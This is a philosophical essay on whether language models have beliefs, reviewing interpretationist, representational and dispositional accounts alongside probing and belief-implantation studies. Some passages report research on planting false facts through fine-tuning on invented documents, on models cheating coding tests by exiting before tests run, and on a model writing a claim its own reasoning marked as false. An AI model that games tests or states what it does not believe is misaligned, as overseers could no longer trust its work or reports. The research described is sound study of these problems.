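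In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald give three tests for whether beliefs explain a system's behaviour well. The explanation should make accurate predictions, apply in a wide range of circumstances, and be easy to use. "The apple wanted to fall" is easy to use but doesn't predict when the apple will fall. "She wanted coffee and thought the café was open" predicts a good deal about what a person will do. Physics could in principle predict more, but nobody could do the calculation. A description of the simple workings of ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist, predicts its mistakes better than any talk of beliefs.

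Lederman and Mahowald think that language models are more like the person than like ELIZA. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will say that Lu teaches students and reads French. The model's weights and training fully explain these answers, but no one could use them to predict what it will say. We can predict it well by supposing that the model believes Lu is a French historian. This can work even when the model makes some things up. If it invents the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge.

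In the Canberra exchange, the results of the tests depend on what else the assistant does. We can predict how it will answer quiz questions and questions about embassies and parliament by saying that it believes Canberra is the capital. But if it adopted whichever city the latest user had named, "It repeats the user's suggestion" would be just as easy to use and more accurate, so an interpretationist would no longer attribute the belief to it.

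Lederman and Mahowald also offer an argument from new names against the view that a language model is like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people wrote and has no beliefs of its own. This view can explain why a photocopied biography refers to Shakespeare: the original did. The view can also explain how a new sentence might inherit its meaning. A program that swapped one name for another might turn a true sentence about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful.

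It is harder to explain how a name refers when the model has just invented it. Asked to choose a historical figure, give the person a new name and describe the person's life, GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was active on the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no one in the training text had used it for him. In a second example, a model draws a picture out of typed characters and names its parts, which didn't exist until the model drew them. On the usual theory, introducing a name takes an intention to use it for something, so the theory can explain both examples if models have intentions.

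People who deny that models have intentions can instead appeal to a human's intention to explain why a name in a model's output refers to someone. The intention could be that of the person who wrote the prompt, but Lederman and Mahowald reply that the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the same prompt. It could instead be the reader's, but the two object that a reader can also learn from a frog that croaks something like "rain" before wet weather, though the croak isn't a word.

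A simpler answer is that the new name may get its reference from its description, which would require no new intention. The description of Marion Starlight consists of old words, such as "Committee of Public Safety", which have inherited their meaning. If the description picks out Robespierre, the name may refer to him too. Showing that a name can acquire a bearer in this way would take more work, but the possibility makes the new names weaker evidence of intentions than they first appear. The case from the professor of French history doesn't depend on these names.

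Blockhead, which finds its replies in a table of every possible conversation, is a problem for interpretationists. We could predict its replies very well by attributing beliefs to it, but not by searching the table ourselves. By the three tests, Blockhead has beliefs. Dennett could reply that the table would be far too large to exist. Anyone who still thinks Blockhead would believe nothing has a reason to look inside a system when deciding whether it has beliefs.

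### Belief as a representation that guides behaviour

On representational accounts, to believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia is to have an internal state that represents it as the capital and guides reasoning and action as beliefs do.

Theories differ about what makes a state a representation. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, take five conditions from these theories and argue that language models satisfy each:

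- the state carries information about the world;
- it helps to cause what the system does;
- the system reasons with it in familiar ways;
- its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents, as when a model's internal arrangement of colours resembles the real relations between them;
- a process of selection produced it, as natural selection or training can.

Othello-GPT provides some of their best evidence, because classifiers predicted the state of the board from its internal activity with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent.

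But representing Canberra is not enough for belief, since a road atlas does that too and believes nothing. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore add that a believer needs robust dispositions to act. They think the main question for language models is whether the outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. On their account, the assistant probably represents Canberra as the capital, but that representation is a belief only if it serves some fairly steady goal. An agent that spends an hour planning a trip could have such a goal even if a chatbot that answers one question does not.

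In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that researchers trying to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity should look for a pattern that distinguishes true sentences from false ones and that the model uses to produce its text. They set four conditions for calling such a pattern belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

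The first is accuracy. The mark should usually be right about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs, because otherwise beliefs wouldn't help to explain the model's success. But accuracy on a set of test sentences is not enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect truth very well. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, which showed that the probes had not been detecting truth.

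The second condition is coherence. A mark that classifies "Canberra is the capital" as true should classify "Canberra is not the capital" as false, and it shouldn't change when someone rephrases the sentence. It should also work for combinations, such as "Canberra is the capital and Sydney is the largest city". Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer won't think that it is both even and odd. Coherence alone doesn't identify belief either, because a mark that tracks what most people in the West think could pass many of the same tests.

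Uniformity, the third condition, requires a model to represent truth in the same way across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on arithmetic. There is some evidence that models don't meet this condition. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the pattern separating true from false could differ even between sentences about cities and their negations. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity matters partly because it makes beliefs easier for us to find. If a model kept track of truth differently for each subject, researchers would have a harder job, but it isn't clear why this would count against the model's having beliefs, since no one requires a person's brain to store geography and arithmetic in the same way.

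The last condition, use, requires the mark to influence what the model writes. Suppose researchers alter a model's activity so that it represents "Umbrellas keep people dry" as false, and it then recommends a newspaper to someone going out in the rain. That would be evidence that the model had been relying on the mark. But a liar also uses her true beliefs, so researchers can't always predict how a change in a model's beliefs should affect its words unless they know what it is trying to do.

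These conditions can separate two assistants that both give in when a user says "surely Sydney". In one, the mark for "Canberra is the capital" stays at "true" while the assistant agrees with the user, and in the other the mark changes too. But the conditions apply at a single time, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how beliefs should change during a conversation. A mark could satisfy all four conditions and still flip whenever a user sounded confident. Someone who thinks that belief requires responsiveness to reasons would therefore add a fifth condition, that the mark change in response to reasons.

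Measuring a model's confidence raises similar problems. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three common methods. Researchers ask the model for a percentage, count how often it gives the same answer over many trials, or read off the probability it assigns to "True". Keeling and Street argue that researchers mean it literally when they attribute confidence to models, and that models plausibly have degrees of belief, though this has not been proven. Even if models do have them, the methods may not measure them. A model's answer that it is "75 per cent sure" could be imitating a well-informed person. If a model gave 99 per cent as its confidence that Canberra is the capital of Australia, answered "Canberra" in 80 trials out of 100, and assigned "True" a probability of 0.6, it would be hard to say which number was its confidence.

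### How deeply models hold implanted facts

Researchers can also study a belief by creating one. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they train a model on thousands of invented articles, textbook passages and news reports that all take the same falsehood for granted. They then test whether the model treats the falsehood as it treats things it learned in pretraining.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually by training it on 40,000 invented documents for each fact. After training on documents in which bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, the model used the wrong temperature in code for a smart oven. They tested whether the facts carried over to related tasks like this one, whether they survived challenges, and whether the model represented them internally as it represents truths. For a strict version of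 the last test, they used a smaller model and looked for any simple pattern of activity that could separate implanted falsehoods from truths.

| Kind of falsehood | Example | Did it survive challenges? | Could the strict test detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually | No |
| A plausible but false event before then | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Usually | Not in three of five subjects |
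| A technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Usually |
| An obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Usually |

Telling the model a falsehood in its instructions also affected related answers, but the model tended to abandon the claim under pressure. It kept most claims implanted by training, even when the researchers warned it that its training had included something false. In the gravity case, the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text. Schwitzgebel would presumably call this an in-between case.

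Slocum and colleagues treat it as evidence of a deep belief when a model defends the belief against a second model, which points out contradictions over four turns of debate. This fits a dispositional account, since people do defend what they believe. But the implanted claims were false and many of the arguments against them were good, so a model that answered to reasons should have given up the claims. The same result can therefore be evidence both that a model has a belief and that it doesn't respond to reasons. Dogmatic people show that it is possible to hold at least some beliefs without responding to reasons.

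To avoid the expense of training a new model for every fact, Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe whatever stood in a marked field at the start of its prompt. In one example, the field contains the claim that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The model must then write an itinerary for visitors to Canada's capital or estimate the city's height above sea level. On simple questions about facts not used in training, the original 8-billion-parameter model acted on the fact without mentioning the field 9 per cent of the time. It did so 65 per cent of the time after training on 100 other facts, and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

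They also checked whether the model's internal activity was pushing it towards words such as "false" and "wrong". In the original model, a false claim in the field raised these words well above their usual level. In the trained model, a false claim raised them no more than a true one did. This suggests that the trained model wasn't internally rejecting the claims while outwardly agreeing with them. But when challenged, it gave up the claims more easily than models trained on a single fact did.

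Sutradhar and Roger count an answer as a failure if the model says that it got the fact from the field, and in a further stage they trained it not to say so. This suits their aim of making the fact work like background knowledge. Before that stage, the trained model sometimes wrote things like "the provided facts state that…". On Sellars's account, this is the better answer, because it gives the real ground for the claim. At other times the model invented supporting authorities. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that the further stage may have taught the model only to stop mentioning the field. They also acknowledge that when they say a model "believes" a fact, they mean that it behaves as if it does.

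An implanted belief can also pass such tests and later fail to have the effects one would expect. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) uses a known side effect of training, in which models that learn to cheat on coding tasks, for instance by ending a program before the tests run, can become malicious in unrelated situations. Telling the models during training that the cheating is acceptable largely prevents this. So a model that already believed the cheating was acceptable should be able to learn it without becoming malicious.

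Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented this kind of cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model approved of it, including in debate, and judged its own cheating more favourably. But when it then learned to cheat, it became more malicious than models that had never read the documents. Its scores for bad behaviour ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over several runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. In a further experiment, the documents linked cheating with new ethical opinions, and models that learned to cheat took on those opinions, as expected. They suggest that the method can add an association more reliably than it can replace one.

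The model may still have had a belief about cheating. A man who grew up in a strict religious family may come to think that dancing isn't wrong, argue for this sincerely, and still feel and act like a sinner when he dances. His new opinion hasn't displaced everything that went with the old one. But the experiment does show that what a model says about a claim, even when challenged, is a poor guide to how that claim will affect what it learns next. On a dispositional account, this effect on learning is another part of the pattern to check.

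### Beliefs that answer to a world

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) argues that belief requires contact with a world against which a claim could turn out to be wrong, and that language models lack this contact. The paper compares two answers to Alice's question about which country lies south of Rwanda. Her friend Bob says he thinks it's Burundi, and BOT, a simple question-answering program built on a language model, says the same. Bob could look at a map, ask somebody or argue the matter out, but BOT can do none of these things.

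Shanahan distinguishes the bare network from the whole system. The network only models which words are likely to follow others, and knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come next is different from knowing where Burundi is. "Little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but there is no fact to know in that case. A whole system could have beliefs, but only if it can distinguish truth from falsehood and update its beliefs on evidence from the world. BOT, the chatbot in Shanahan's example, can't do this, so Alice's remark that it "knew" the answer is only a convenient way of speaking, like saying that a phone thinks it is in the car park.

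The claim about the network is hasty. Probing experiments suggest that networks do separate some true sentences from false ones, although they were originally trained to predict text. The claim about whole systems was reasonable for a program like BOT, and Shanahan does not rule out that some system based on a language model could have beliefs. When a user says "surely Sydney", an agent that opens an official page and answers according to what it finds does something BOT could not. The coding agent that withdraws its explanation after a failed test does more, because the test can contradict that explanation in a way nobody planned.

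This condition is much less demanding than judgement. Malcolm's dog meets the condition if the lack of a scent can make it leave the oak. The condition also explains why the same network might have beliefs as part of one system but not as part of another.

### From answers to beliefs

Cappelen and Dever think that all these tests start in the wrong place. We don't examine one another's brains, or settle on a theory of belief, before concluding that other people believe things. They propose to start from what anyone can observe in a conversation:

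1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. If we ask for the capital of France, it tells us that it is Paris.
2. Whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows something believes it.
3. Whatever answers questions acts, whatever acts has intentions, and whatever has intentions has goals.
4. Therefore ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

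They call the conclusion that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent the Whole Hog Thesis. The steps in premises 2 and 3 rest on evidence rather than definition. A correct answer, they say, is strong evidence of a belief, just as seeing Jones standing over a corpse with a knife is strong evidence that he is the murderer. The mere possibility that Jones is innocent doesn't weaken the case against him, and they say the mere possibility of a system like Blockhead doesn't weaken the evidence of belief either.

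One argument for premise 1 is that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without them. Hardly anyone believes a refrigerator is listening, and the people fooled by the chatbot ELIZA soon realised their mistake. But most of these cases were easy. Until recently, only people could hold a long conversation, so the rule "If it converses, it has a mind" never failed. That record tells us little about how well people will judge language models. Developers train these models on human conversation, so a model would sound like someone with beliefs whether or not it had any.

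The argument also depends on what "answers" means. The almanac program answers questions about capitals in the sense that it reliably prints the right city. If premise 1 uses "answers" only in this sense, premise 2 is false. If answering a question involves understanding it and saying what one takes to be true, premise 2 is plausible but critics will reject premise 1. Cappelen and Dever reply that if a model's correct answers didn't come from knowledge, they would be an unexplained fluke. But an accurate internal record would explain them, and whether such a record is knowledge is a further question.

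Against the demand that a believer must update on evidence, Cappelen and Dever reply that many people are dogmatic and still have beliefs. This doesn't meet the demand, which is for the ability to update, because even the most dogmatic person can change his mind about everyday matters such as where he left his keys. Their better reply is an example in which ChatGPT does update. They told it about a bag with 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and it was 99.9 per cent confident that a marble picked at random was red. When they added that the marble was small, its confidence that the marble was red dropped to zero. It then called the marble only "very likely" blue, which was too cautious, but its answer had changed in the direction the evidence supported. They add that a model, like anyone else, can get evidence about marbles by being told about them.

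They also suggest how a model might come to believe something it was never told in conversation, such as that the capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar. Training disposes the model to say this, and on their account it believes it because of that disposition. The model's inclination to continue a text in a certain way gives it a kind of evidence, much as a speaker's sense that a sentence sounds wrong is evidence about grammar.

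Cappelen and Dever suggest, as a rough sketch, that a model believes what it is disposed to say. In Anthropic's tests, instructions disposed a model to write that the moon landing was a fake, even as it marked the claim as false in its reasoning. By that account, the model believed the landing was a fake for as long as the instructions lasted. It is more natural to say that it wrote something it didn't believe, but then believing something must be different from being disposed to say it.

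### The cost of each way out

Accounts that require little for belief have trouble excluding very simple systems. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote in 1979 that even a thermostat has beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. Some philosophers agree, but say that these beliefs are minimal. Chalmers reserves the term quasi-belief for states that meet only such weak conditions. Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions could exclude the thermostat, because it can't represent combinations, such as the room's being cold and the window's being open. But a condition on logical combinations might exclude dogs as well. The Stoic Chrysippus is said to have described a hound that came to a meeting of three paths, sniffed at two of them, and ran down the third without sniffing. If the hound was reasoning, some dogs can represent "this path or that one", but it may have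 run down the third path only because it was eager.

These accounts may also lose the difference between holding a view and being disposed to produce it. A representational account preserves some of it, because a model can write one thing and internally represent another as true. But the model with the inverse cube law represented gravity well enough to solve problems using that law, and still called the law an error when reading about it. We could ask a person in that position which she really thinks, and she would have to make up her mind. If belief doesn't require judgement, the model may have no such question to settle.

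Requiring judgement for belief preserves that question, but it also means denying that dogs and infants have beliefs. A defender can reply that a dog has some other state, which registers where the cat went and guides its barking. We would then use this state to explain the dog's behaviour exactly as we now use belief, so the change is mostly one of vocabulary. The conclusion that language models have no beliefs would also be less striking, because they might still have whatever state dogs have.

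The third option is to recognise two kinds of belief. Dennett himself distinguished beliefs, which he attributed to animals, from opinions, which only language users have. Having an opinion means taking a stand on whether a sentence is true. The dog believes that the cat is in the oak, but it has no opinion on whether the sentence "The cat is in the oak" is true.

A text-only assistant has no surroundings to keep track of, so it has few, if any, beliefs of the kind a dog has. Its output looks much more like opinions. But having an opinion means taking a stand on a sentence, which is very close to judging that the sentence is true. So judgement is still required for the states that a language model would be most likely to have.

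Distinguishing two kinds of belief also doesn't tell anyone which kind to look for. A blind man who lets his guide dog lead him across a road relies on the dog's awareness of the traffic. He needs the dog to be right and to act on what it notices, but he doesn't need it to have reasons it could give. If it makes a mistake, he may have it retrained. Someone who uses an AI assistant to book a flight can trust it in the same way, provided it represents the facts accurately and writes what it represents as true. Blame seems to require more, because it makes sense only if the one who went wrong could have been expected to do better for a reason.

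Testimony is harder to classify. When the assistant answers "Canberra", a user can treat the answer as a sign from something reliable, like the guide dog's stopping at the kerb, or he can take the assistant's word for it, as he would a friend's. If the assistant cites an official page as its grounds, he can read the page himself, and it hardly matters which kind of belief the assistant had. It matters more when he can't check the grounds and has to rely on the assistant's judgement.
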